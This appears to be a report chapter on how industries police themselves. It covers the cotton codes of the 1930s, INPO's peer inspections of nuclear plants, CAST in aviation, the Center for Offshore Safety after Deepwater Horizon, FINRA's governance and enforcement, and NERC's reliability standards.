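The National Industrial Recovery Act became law in June 1933. It let trade associations write "codes of fair competition" for their industries. Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry, including those outside the association, which addressed free riding. Firms that followed the code were exempt from antitrust law, which addressed their fear of prosecution. In return, the act required the codes to guarantee workers the right to organise and bargain collectively.

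Cotton was the first industry to get a code. The 20-member committee that negotiated it included the presidents of the institute and both regional associations. Time reported that Amoskeag, a New Hampshire company with the world's largest mill, had protested bitterly against the 40-hour week but did not dissent once the institute agreed to raise pay by $2. The code set minimum wages of $13 a week in the North and $12 in the South, so southern owners accepted a national rule but kept part of their cost advantage. It also limited machines to two 40-hour shifts a week.

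The institute's members then dominated the authority that enforced the code. Schultz describes the arrangement as more a partnership with private industry than a government programme, and says the institute had the upper hand. He cites a 1934 strike, which collapsed soon after the institute rejected Roosevelt's attempt to intervene for the workers. Roosevelt still ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the mills' labour costs, profits and investments, as the strike's board of inquiry had recommended.

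The compulsory code could shorten mills' hours but could not increase demand for cloth, and the economic results were poor. Textile World reported that mill activity rose from 51% of capacity in July 1932 to 129% in June 1933, but the code took effect only in July 1933, so it could not have directly caused the rise. Ferguson reported that 302 spinning and weaving companies lost almost twice as much in the first half of 1935 as in the second half of 1934, and the code was in force for nearly all of that time.

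Other manufacturers were tired of the system by the spring of 1934. One trade editor complained of receiving seven and a half pounds of mail in one day from the National Recovery Administration, the agency that ran the codes. In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the system in a case about a Brooklyn poultry business. It held that Congress had delegated too much of its lawmaking power and had regulated local trade outside federal control.

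The Cotton-Textile Institute lost its legal powers but kept operating. It celebrated its tenth anniversary in 1936 and merged with the southern association in 1949. The northern association remained separate, and the Northern Textile Association succeeded it in 1953.

### Did officials or firms take the first step?

Historians disagree about how much of this Washington started. In Hart's account, officials often took the initiative. He follows the historian Ellis Hawley, who argued in 1974 that Hoover had a "vision of an 'associative state'", in which government would prompt private institutions to reform themselves. Kirat and Marty put more weight on companies, which they say largely started the debates about managing competition. Shaffer goes furthest, arguing in *In Restraint of Trade* that business leaders sought government-backed controls to protect themselves from competition. Galambos's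 study of the cotton institute supports a middle position, in which business and government adjusted to each other over several years.

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different activities. Manufacturers who wanted steadier prices rarely needed officials to prompt them to cooperate. *Coping with Competition* (Harris, 2012) describes how stove makers began with open price-fixing in the 1870s and, when that failed, turned to uniform cost accounting and joint regulation with a strong craft union. Such firms lacked a way to enforce their agreements, and in 1933 many looked to Washington for one. Shaffer's argument is strongest for these firms, although his book also acknowledges that business leaders disagreed about political programmes, according to a review from the Independent Institute.

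Officials did more to start the work on standard sizes and shared research. Hoover's staff ran the campaign, provided the laboratory and in some industries set up the committee. But the idea was not always new, since lumber leaders had discussed standardisation in public as early as 1912. The department could do little when an association's members ignored the list of sizes they had just agreed on.

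## How did accidents lead governments to press for industry safety bodies?

Officials can make a stronger case for companies to cooperate after a disaster than Hoover's department could in the 1920s. A reactor accident or an air crash frightens the customers and neighbours of every company in the industry, including the careful ones, and companies know that Congress may respond with new laws.

Presidential commissions investigated disasters in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and urged companies in each industry to work together on safety. Each industry then formed a joint body, although no law required it. (Electric utilities likewise formed the council now called NERC after a blackout in 1965.) The nuclear body inspects and grades its members' plants. The aviation body studies accidents and agrees on ways to prevent them, while the offshore oil body writes audit methods and accredits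 auditors.

### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979, part of a nuclear reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Two weeks later, President Jimmy Carter set up a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems", according to Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*.

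The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) warned that meeting government regulations does not guarantee safety. The commission wanted strict federal standards, but it wrote that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". It asked companies to write standards for management and operating procedures, arrange independent evaluations, and share what each plant learned from experience. It said that a company that could not show competent management should not get an operating licence. It also asked the state agencies that set electricity prices to consider the cost of safety measures, because a utility that could not recover the money might delay the work.

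The companies had already started. Kemeny's commission named the "recently created" Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible home for the programme. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, dates INPO's creation to December 1979, two months after Kemeny's report. Both accounts could be right if the companies announced the institute before formally opening it.

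Before the accident, nuclear utilities kept to themselves. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), reports that officials remembered each one as an "island unto itself" or an "independent barony". His title describes how executives saw their position after the accident, when one badly run plant could ruin the business for all of them. Rees argues that they united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". He calls the result communitarian regulation, in which the members of an industry hold each other to shared standards of conduct. But a utility could still hope to free ride on the others' efforts, so INPO needed ways to get utilities to act on its findings.

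**Plant visits.** By 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, according to the Oil Spill Commission. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Including staff from other companies in an inspection team, a practice called peer review, gives INPO current expertise and lets the visitors take useful ideas back to their own plants.

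The team studied the site's data for two weeks, spent two weeks at the plant, and took another week or two to write its report and review it with INPO's president. Inspectors watched operators in simulator exercises and examined maintenance, engineering and training. The report was not a checklist, because INPO did not want managers to think only about ticking boxes. INPO then posted useful lessons on a private website for the whole industry, without naming the plant.

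INPO now also monitors plants between visits. INPO's Jeff Place described the system in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Staff collect data on equipment, monthly power output and unusual events, and a utility can compare its reactors with others in the industry. If the monitoring or a peer review reveals a serious enough gap, INPO issues an "area for improvement" finding.

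INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s. It did not publish the grades. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and told them how every site had done. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why at the meeting, and others could offer to lend staff to a struggling plant. At the dinner that followed, INPO named and congratulated only the sites with a 1, a grade that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

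Insurance was, in effect, a benefit only for INPO members. Plant owners insured themselves against damage and interruptions through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff could read INPO's grades at INPO's office but not take copies, and it charged less to insure the best sites. A utility that left INPO would have had to tell the insurer and show how it would get equivalent oversight. In practice, the insurer's board would soon have discussed cancelling the utility's cover. No utility had tried to leave INPO by 2010.

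Each utility paid INPO according to the number of reactors it owned, and the budget for 2010 was $99 million. INPO had about 400 employees and matched industry salaries, so it could hire people as expert as those they inspected, which would have been harder for a government agency. But the board that approved the budget consisted mainly of utility executives. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial, and has criticised some inspections as not rigorous enough.

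### The regulator behind INPO

*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, a 2010 Claims Journal article, attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and harsh private criticism rather than federal authority or penalties. But INPO's best-known confrontation suggests that federal authority also mattered.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response, so it scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent letters setting out its concerns. These concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, to order the plant to shut down. The company then had to submit a recovery plan to the NRC. INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the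 plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

At least three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals. Private pressure alone did not fix the plant, but INPO's evidence helped the NRC act, and the NRC's order gave INPO's criticism more force. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. A utility that ignores INPO therefore risks action by the NRC, which can close its reactors.

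The industry's performance improved. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the three years to 2010, according to Claims Journal. The Oil Spill Commission also reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of collective radiation accidents since the 1980s. It concluded that INPO "does appear to have helped".

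Stronger evidence that INPO improved safety is hard to find, because every nuclear utility belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison. Tighter federal requirements after the accident and operators' decades of added experience could also explain some of the improvement. Gains in running time were measured from a low starting point, the year after a major accident. Running time is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant can keep running when it should stop for repairs. INPO's grades are secret, which may help staff admit mistakes but prevents outside researchers from checking whether plants improved after a bad grade.

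### The White House commission and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In aviation, the pressure came from 13 major fatal accidents on American airlines between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people. In AeroSafety World (2007), Robert Matthews, an analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who took part in the joint safety work, described the public's loss of confidence. After TWA Flight 800 crashed off Long Island in July 1996, President Bill Clinton appointed a commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore.

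In its *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997), the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security put the fatal accident rate at 0.3 per million departures. The rate was low, but it had barely changed for two decades, so the number of crashes would rise as traffic grew. Boeing projected that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week. The commission asked government and industry to "reduce the aviation fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years".

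The commission's members wanted the government to set goals and let companies help decide how to meet them, since this could be faster than writing rules. Boeing, for example, had agreed to modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737s and could finish many of them before the government completed a rule requiring the work. The commission added that the government should still use its full authority against companies that would not cooperate.

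Again, the industry began before the commission reported. Boeing, the main airline association and the largest pilots' union founded a joint safety team in January 1997, and Gore delivered the report the next month. William Bozin of the airline association writes in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that they chose to start without the government. They published a safety agenda in December 1997. The FAA announced a similar one in April 1998, and by the middle of the year the two sides were designing a single body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). The FAA dates CAST to 1997, when the industry's team began.

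CAST is less purely an industry body than INPO, because its members include the FAA, NASA and the Defense Department as well as manufacturers, airline associations and pilots' unions. Industry and government each supply a co-chair. Members send officials senior enough to commit their organisations to action, so agreements don't have to wait for approval from someone who wasn't in the discussion.

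CAST's first study dealt with crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, often at night or in cloud. One team took ten well-documented accident reports, set out the sequence of events in each, and listed what had gone wrong. It then proposed 106 ways to prevent such accidents and scored them for effectiveness. A second team assessed whether each proposal was technically possible, affordable, practical for airlines and acceptable to the public, how soon it could be ready, and whether it needed a lengthy change in regulations. CAST then studied landing accidents in the same way and produced another 192 proposals. The second team dropped the weaker ideas and combined others into 13 projects covering both kinds of accident.

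The work depended on companies sharing evidence of their own mistakes. Gore's commission had warned that people would not volunteer such evidence if it could expose trade secrets, get them fired or help someone sue or penalise them. Congress had recently protected some voluntarily supplied safety data from public disclosure. CAST added a rule that nobody may pass on a member's sensitive data without that member's consent.

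About ten years later, the FAA and the industry began pooling flight data and voluntary reports from many airlines. By 2018 the system covered operators responsible for 99% of American commercial flights, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The shared data showed that terrain alarms sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to distrust them. CAST agreed on two changes, and reports of false warnings fell. An airline with only its own data might have blamed the false warnings on chance or a few nervous crews.

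CAST itself can do little to an airline that ignores its advice. Members make voluntary commitments and decide by consensus, and unlike INPO, CAST does not inspect or grade its members. But the FAA can apply some pressure. Its inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks CAST identified, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't.

### What happened to the fatal accident rate?

AeroSafety World reports that the risk of a fatal accident had fallen by 73% by 2007, just short of the target. CAST produced this estimate itself. Its analysts scored past accidents by severity, estimated how much each safety project would reduce the risk of a similar accident, and accounted for how far companies had carried out the projects. The result is mainly a calculation about known kinds of accident, so it can differ from the actual change in the number of crashes.

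The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that fatal crashes had fallen 65% in a decade. The FAA says fatality risk fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, but credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. Fatal accidents were so rare by then that a single crash could change the figures considerably.

CAST did at least choose important problems. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the FAA's wider programme addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997. CAST expected its measures to cost $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million in accident costs every year. These too are the programme's own estimates, but the gap is wide enough to allow for considerable error.

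### Deepwater Horizon and the Center for Offshore Safety

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. President Barack Obama announced a commission a month later. In January 2011 its co-chairs told Congress that the industry needed "self-policing mechanisms that supplement governmental enforcement" (*Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*).

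The commission had evidence that the dangers of drilling did not fully explain the industry's accidents. From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission recommended an institute based on INPO, where permanent staff and experts on loan would audit companies. Firms might then have to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers.

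But it did not think the oil industry could simply copy INPO. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while oil companies move rigs between different geological settings and use many technologies. They also have more trade secrets to protect and would want assurance against antitrust claims. An editorial in the Oil & Gas Journal, *The spill report*, raised similar difficulties but said the industry should still find an adapted version intriguing.

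The commission was firmest that the American Petroleum Institute (API) should not run the new safety institute. Oil companies had founded the API after the First World War, and it was both the industry's main lobby and the leading writer of its safety standards. In December 2010, commission staff said that a lobbying group should not operate the new body (Insurance Journal, 2010). In its final report, the commission called it "essential that the safety enterprise operate apart from the API".

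The commission objected partly because API had for years led opposition to a rule requiring every offshore operator to have a complete safety management system. The government introduced that rule in autumn 2010, after the disaster. The commission also objected to how API wrote standards. API's committees worked by consensus, which favours a standard that nearly every company already meets. Industry officials told the commission that API's proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator" instead of the best practice. The Interior Department had adopted many API standards as regulations, so a weak standard could also weaken the law.

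API replied that the industry was already acting. It had told the commission in August and October 2010 that it was reviewing five other safety programmes, according to Hydro International's *API Blessing for Safety Centre*. API complained that the final report, released in January 2011, "casts doubt on an entire industry based on its study of a single incident" (National Geographic, 2011). In *Our Commitment to Safety* (2011), API's president, Jack Gerard, pointed to the more than 42,000 wells the industry had drilled in the Gulf over 60 years.

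On 17 March 2011 API's board approved a Center for Offshore Safety. API answered the objection about lobbying by placing the Center in its standards and certification arm, which had separate funding and was audited by outside accreditation bodies. Douglas McIntyre, in *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry* (2011), took this to mean that API's lobbyists would not run the Center. This arrangement separated the Center from API's lobbying in funding and daily management more than in control. The same board that directed API's lobbying had approved the Center and told API to develop it, as Nick Snow reported for the Oil & Gas Journal.

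The Center took on a narrower role than the commission had proposed. It wrote audit methods and accredited the independent firms that did the audits. From June 2015 a federal rule required all offshore operators to use independent auditors, and the regulator gave the Center a part in running the system, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Is Focused on Prevention to Avoid Injuries*. But operators did not have to join the Center, so a member that disliked its demands could leave and keep drilling.

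Many oil and gas companies never joined the Center. In May 2016 its members included 14 operators and six drilling contractors, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*. About 75 operators and 17 drilling contractors worked in the Gulf of Mexico at the time, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*. The low number is partly because the Center admitted only deepwater companies as full members until early 2015.

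The National Academies, which advise the government on science, repeated the demand for an independent body in *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* (2016). They suggested that the Center could separate from API and that every company working offshore should have to join. Charlie Williams, the Center's director, replied in *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2016) that the Center's documents were free to everyone and that essentially every required audit had used its methods. His reply answers the complaint that outsiders missed useful advice better than it answers the call for independence. A company that downloads an audit guide still doesn't have to explain a bad result to its competitors.

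By 2023, companies responsible for two-thirds of offshore production were active in the Center, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023). The study's committee judged that the industry was managing the risk of a catastrophe considerably better than before 2010, and credited the mandatory safety systems, tighter rules on well control, better training and more data sharing. However, it had too little data on trends to estimate the change in risk, so the Center's own contribution is unclear. The committee also found that companies remained wary of sharing data because of legal liability, despite government protections for those that did.

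### How much did the commissions cause?

In all three industries, companies had taken a first joint step before the commission finished its work.

| Industry | Main accident | Companies' first joint step | Commission's final report | Body formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | March 1979 | By October 1979 | October 1979 | December 1979 |
| Aviation | July 1996 | January 1997 | February 1997 | Mid-1998 |
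| Offshore oil | April 2010 | By August 2010 | January 2011 | March 2011 |

The final reports therefore did not start this work, although the investigations may have. Executives knew that a commission was examining their industry and might recommend changes they would like less than their own. They also had their own reasons to act, because another accident could have driven away customers or closed plants.

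The reports had more influence over what the bodies did. CAST adopted the target of an 80% reduction, and INPO carried out the independent evaluations that Kemeny's commission had wanted. The oil companies accepted audits but rejected a body independent of API. Their industry was more fragmented than nuclear power, but Rees's account of nuclear utilities before 1979 suggests that fragmentation need not be permanent. The oil companies also already had an association that could take on the work, and no insurer required them to join a safety body. The oil spill commission noted that the government could make participation a condition of drilling on federal property, but participation was still voluntary in 2023.

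A disaster's influence can also fade. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, the industry promised substantial funding for cleanup research, partly through a new non-profit company. The Oil Spill Commission found that companies soon forgot the commitment. When the Deepwater Horizon well blew out 21 years later, crews still used much the same booms, skimmers and chemical dispersants.

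## What changes when the law backs an industry body?

Membership of INPO and the Center for Offshore Safety was voluntary. American stockbrokers and the American power grid have private bodies whose rules bind every firm by law, subject to a public agency's review. This is called delegated self-regulation. The brokers' body has had some legal backing since 1939. The grid's body operated for almost four decades before it gained legal backing, so its record allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

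### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

Investment bankers, like cotton mills, had a code under the 1933 recovery law. After the Supreme Court ended the codes, the bankers' committee stayed together. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, wanted a replacement for the code. Stock exchanges already policed their own members, but thousands of dealers traded shares outside the exchanges, and the SEC didn't have the staff to watch them all.

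The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of these dealers to register with the SEC, write rules against fraud and unfair practices, and punish members who broke them. The dealers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) themselves the next year. Congress had invited them to do so through the Act, although a federal judge wrote in 2026 that they had formed the NASD "without any government intervention", according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

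The act left membership voluntary, but it let NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other. This gave members a strong selective benefit, because outsiders had to buy at the price the public paid, which left little room for profit.

Congress made membership in the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) compulsory in 1983, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, a survey of court cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In 2007 NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange staff who regulated member firms and became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, and the roughly 630,000 people who sell securities for them must also register with it.

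### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board has 22 seats. Eleven go to public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm, ten go to the industry, and one goes to the chief executive. FINRA reserves three of the industry seats for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large firms. There are 2,832 small firms and 155 large ones, so each small-firm seat represents 944 firms and each large-firm seat represents about 52.

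The public majority stems from a scandal in the 1990s, when NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, and suggested that the dealers were colluding. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq adequately and that dealers had undue influence over NASD's regulatory work. NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including one on public representation (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026).

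In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that it finished selling Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff now decide whom to penalise, and that the board would benefit from more industry expertise. The sale removed the conflict behind the 1996 case, but FINRA still polices the firms that fund it.

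### How a rule becomes binding

FINRA's staff usually draft a rule with advice from committees of member firms and then ask for comments. Once the board approves the draft, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it and invites public comments. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with federal securities law, and normally has up to 240 days to decide. An approved rule has the force of law. The SEC can also add to, change or delete any FINRA rule on its own initiative.

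Some rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them with the SEC. An SEC notice (2026) describes a fee change that FINRA filed that April as one of these. The SEC can still suspend such a change afterwards.

A recent rule on brokers' outside jobs took 18 months to go from FINRA's first request for comments to SEC approval, even though it mostly reduced paperwork. The old rules required brokers to tell their firm about almost any paid outside work, and the new one focuses on work related to investments. FINRA asked for comments in March 2025 and proposed the rule to the SEC the following January. The SEC approved it on 15 September 2026, but firms then had to wait for FINRA to announce a starting date, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Approves FINRA's New “Outside Activities” Rule* (2026).

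### Examinations, fines and fees

FINRA chooses firms for routine examinations based on risk. It carried out 970 of these examinations in 2025, about three for every ten members, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns, and it used computers to search trading records for signs of manipulation.

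If the staff find a serious violation, they may settle with the firm or bring a formal complaint. A hearing officer employed by FINRA hears the complaint, usually with two panellists from the industry. The firm can appeal to a FINRA council of industry and non-industry members, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the industry and suspended another 235. It also suspended four firms and expelled one. It imposed $77.6 million in fines and ordered firms and brokers to pay $17.1 million to harmed customers. Member firms took in $776.8 billion that year, according to FINRA, so the fines came to about one cent for every $100 of revenue. The threat of losing the right to trade probably deters most firms much more than a fine does.

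Fines don't fund FINRA's ordinary operations. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) excludes them from the operating budget and from decisions about staff pay, so that nobody has a reason to punish firms for money. The budget expects $1,623 million in revenue:

| Source | 2026 budget |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees, based mainly on firms' revenue, trading and number of brokers | $1,089 million |
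| Fees for services such as registration and qualification exams | $420 million |
| Work under contract, mostly for stock exchanges | $114 million |

FINRA planned to spend $1.224 billion on operations in 2026, about 10% less than it budgeted for 2025, plus $140 million on new projects. A buyout and reorganisation reduced its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025. It has $2.3 billion in reserves, which came originally from the sale of Nasdaq. FINRA returned $150 million to its members because higher trading volumes had brought in more fees than it expected.

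### Too close to brokers, or too powerful?

Lawyers who represent investors think FINRA favours the industry. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of these lawyers, questions whether the public governors represent the public and argues that FINRA at least appears slow to support changes that would help investors at the industry's expense. These lawyers earn their living from claims against brokers, but the Nasdaq scandal shows that their concern has some basis.

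FINRA's disciplinary cases fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA may have become more lenient, brokers may be behaving better, or a shrinking staff may be able to handle fewer cases. FINRA also commissioned an outside review of its enforcement work. The reviewers, a law professor and a former SEC commissioner, recommended clearer standards and better communication with firms, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Forward Report May Reshape Enforcement Expectations for Member Firms*. These recommendations address brokers' complaints more than investors'.

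Brokers have challenged FINRA's powers in court. In 2022, FINRA fined Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. Alpine argued that FINRA was unconstitutional either as a private company, because Congress had given it government power without enough supervision, or as part of the government, because the officers who hear its cases should be appointed by someone in government and are not.

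In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with Alpine on one point, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The law blog Notice & Comment explains that expulsion forces a firm to close its securities business, which a later review cannot reverse. FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC can review an expulsion before it takes effect. In 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case, largely because the SEC can review FINRA's penalties and change its rules. Alpine plans to appeal.

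Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA compiled. Both he and Howell could be right, since Howell is arguing about what the SEC is allowed to do and Kennedy about what it does in practice.

The right to a jury is less settled. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that people the SEC accuses of fraud are entitled to a jury before they pay a civil penalty. Eric Smith, who controlled a brokerage firm, argued that the decision should also apply to FINRA. An appeals court rejected his claim in 2026 because he hadn't raised it with the SEC first, but the majority indicated that he might otherwise have had a good case. Quinn Emanuel reports that one judge, Eric Murphy, added that nineteenth-century brokers chose to accept an exchange's discipline when they joined it, but that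 brokers have had no choice since 1983. Compulsory membership prevents free riding, but it also weakens the argument that members consented to FINRA's procedures.

Legal challenges to FINRA continue. Two member firms and their chief executive sued in Delaware in April 2026, alleging that business partners cut them off after FINRA published its accusations, before any hearing. In October another broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its own hearings (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

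### The power grid's voluntary rules

On 9 November 1965 a protective device at a power station in Ontario disconnected a transmission line whose current had exceeded the device's setting. The power moved to neighbouring lines, which then overloaded, and about 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States lost electricity. Utilities had connected their networks so they could help each other, but the connections also let one company's failure spread to the rest.

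The Federal Power Commission, which then regulated electricity, called for a national council to coordinate the utilities. In 1967 it also proposed a law to strengthen its own authority over reliability. The utilities formed their council in June 1968, and the law never passed. The council is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

NERC wrote operating policies and relied on peer pressure to get utilities to follow them. Compliance was easier while each utility had a local monopoly and could recover its costs from customers. In the 1990s regulators opened wholesale electricity to competition, and a utility that spent less on staff or tree trimming could gain an advantage while its neighbours shared the risk. After two large blackouts in the West in 1996, expert panels warned that voluntary compliance would no longer be enough. NERC itself asked Congress for enforceable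 rules, but the proposal stalled along with other energy legislation.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators didn't notice. Over the next hour and a half, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that had grown too tall. The operators didn't understand how weak their system had become, so they didn't reduce demand or properly warn neighbouring grid operators. Another major line failed soon after 4 p.m. Within about ten minutes, some 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had no power.

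A joint American and Canadian task force found seven violations of NERC's policies, by FirstEnergy and by the regional organisations meant to oversee the grid. NERC could not fine the violators. The task force's first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties. It also found some of the rules vague, which would have made them hard to enforce even with legal backing.

### NERC after 2005

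The Energy Policy Act of 2005 told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission, to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006. The standards bind every owner, operator and user of the main transmission grid, including companies that are not NERC members, so Congress dealt with free riding without making anyone join. FERC-approved charges on electricity suppliers pay for the American part of the work.

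Companies affected by a proposed standard vote on it in groups, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. The standard normally needs two-thirds support, with votes weighted so that the largest group cannot outvote all the others. It then goes to NERC's trustees, who must be independent of the industry, and to FERC. FERC can approve the standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself. NERC and its regional partners audit companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. The act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

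FERC approved the first 83 standards in March 2007, and they became enforceable that June. In February 2008, an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled protective equipment while looking for a fault, causing a blackout across parts of the state. The company agreed to pay $25 million. FirstEnergy had faced no such penalty for its breaches of NERC policy in 2003.

It is harder to show that the new powers made the grid more reliable. Outages caused by trees growing into major lines became rare, but FERC had ordered utilities to report on their tree trimming in 2004, three years before anyone could be fined. Other changes could also have improved reliability. The 2005 act offered higher returns to companies that built transmission lines, utilities improved operator training, and federal grants after 2009 helped them install better sensors. Electricity demand almost stopped growing after 2007,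 which put less strain on the network. Very large blackouts are too rare to show whether the new powers helped. The two in the Northeast were 38 years apart, so a couple of decades without another would not be surprising even if nothing had changed.

Serious failures also continued. In September 2011 a blackout cut off 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. Investigators again found that operators could not see enough of what was happening on neighbouring systems.

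The Texas power failures of 2011 and 2021 give more direct evidence on voluntary rules. Cold weather shut down power plants in February 2011, and federal and NERC investigators recommended that owners protect their equipment from freezing. NERC had the power to enforce a standard by then, but it issued voluntary guidance instead. In 2021, many plants froze again and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. FERC approved mandatory cold-weather standards that August. The voluntary guidance had clearly not been enough, and NERC's legal authority did not help the Texas plants until NERC used it.

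### The price of legal authority

Legal backing can protect a body's members from antitrust claims as well as compel them to follow its rules. The Maloney Act included a clause giving it priority over any conflicting federal law. In 1975 the Supreme Court threw out a government antitrust case about sales of mutual fund shares, partly because the SEC already supervised the practices at issue. The 2005 electricity law has no similar clause, and NERC still gives antitrust warnings at its meetings. The securities exemption depends on active supervision, so a body for AI developers modeled on FINRA might not have the same protection without a government regulator overseeing it.

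A supervising agency can also reconsider what it has delegated. The SEC had required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock and options orders. In November 2026 it proposed to take direct control of the system, which had cost nearly $250 million a year to run. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC blamed the difficulty of running the system on governance divided among 29 self-regulators. Political appointees lead both the SEC and FERC, so an election can change how much either agency asks of the private bodies it supervises.

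Penalties require procedures that take time. NERC at first had to put even minor breaches, such as missing paperwork, through a full enforcement process, and thousands of cases piled up. In 2012 FERC accepted a simpler process for small problems that companies had already fixed.

The threat of a fine can also make companies less willing to discuss their mistakes. Transmission companies wanted somewhere to compare problems and inspect each other's work in confidence, as nuclear utilities did through INPO. They started a forum for this within NERC in 2007, the year the standards became enforceable, and in 2010 they made it a separate organisation with no power to penalise anyone.

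## What lets one body hold together rivals from different regions?

The law keeps brokers in FINRA and utilities under NERC's rules, whether or not they like it. A voluntary body has to give firms reasons to stay, even when their costs, plants and local politics differ. Seven conditions make that easier. Some appear in the American cases, and others come from research on developing countries, where governments' treatment of business associations has ranged from handing one a national tax to banning another.

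### Coffee growers, manufacturers and the state

Some business associations do useful work, such as training workers or helping suppliers and customers to coordinate, although most theory treats them as groups that seek favours from government. *Business Associations and Economic Development* (Doner and Schneider, 2000) draws on research from a wide range of developing countries to explain why. The useful associations tended to be well organised and well staffed, with most of their industry as members and good ways of settling members' disagreements. They also tended to offer valuable benefits reserved for members, which governments often supplied. Doner and Schneider add that internal strength is not enough, since a strong association can also use its power to win favours. Competitive markets and a strong state push it towards more productive work.

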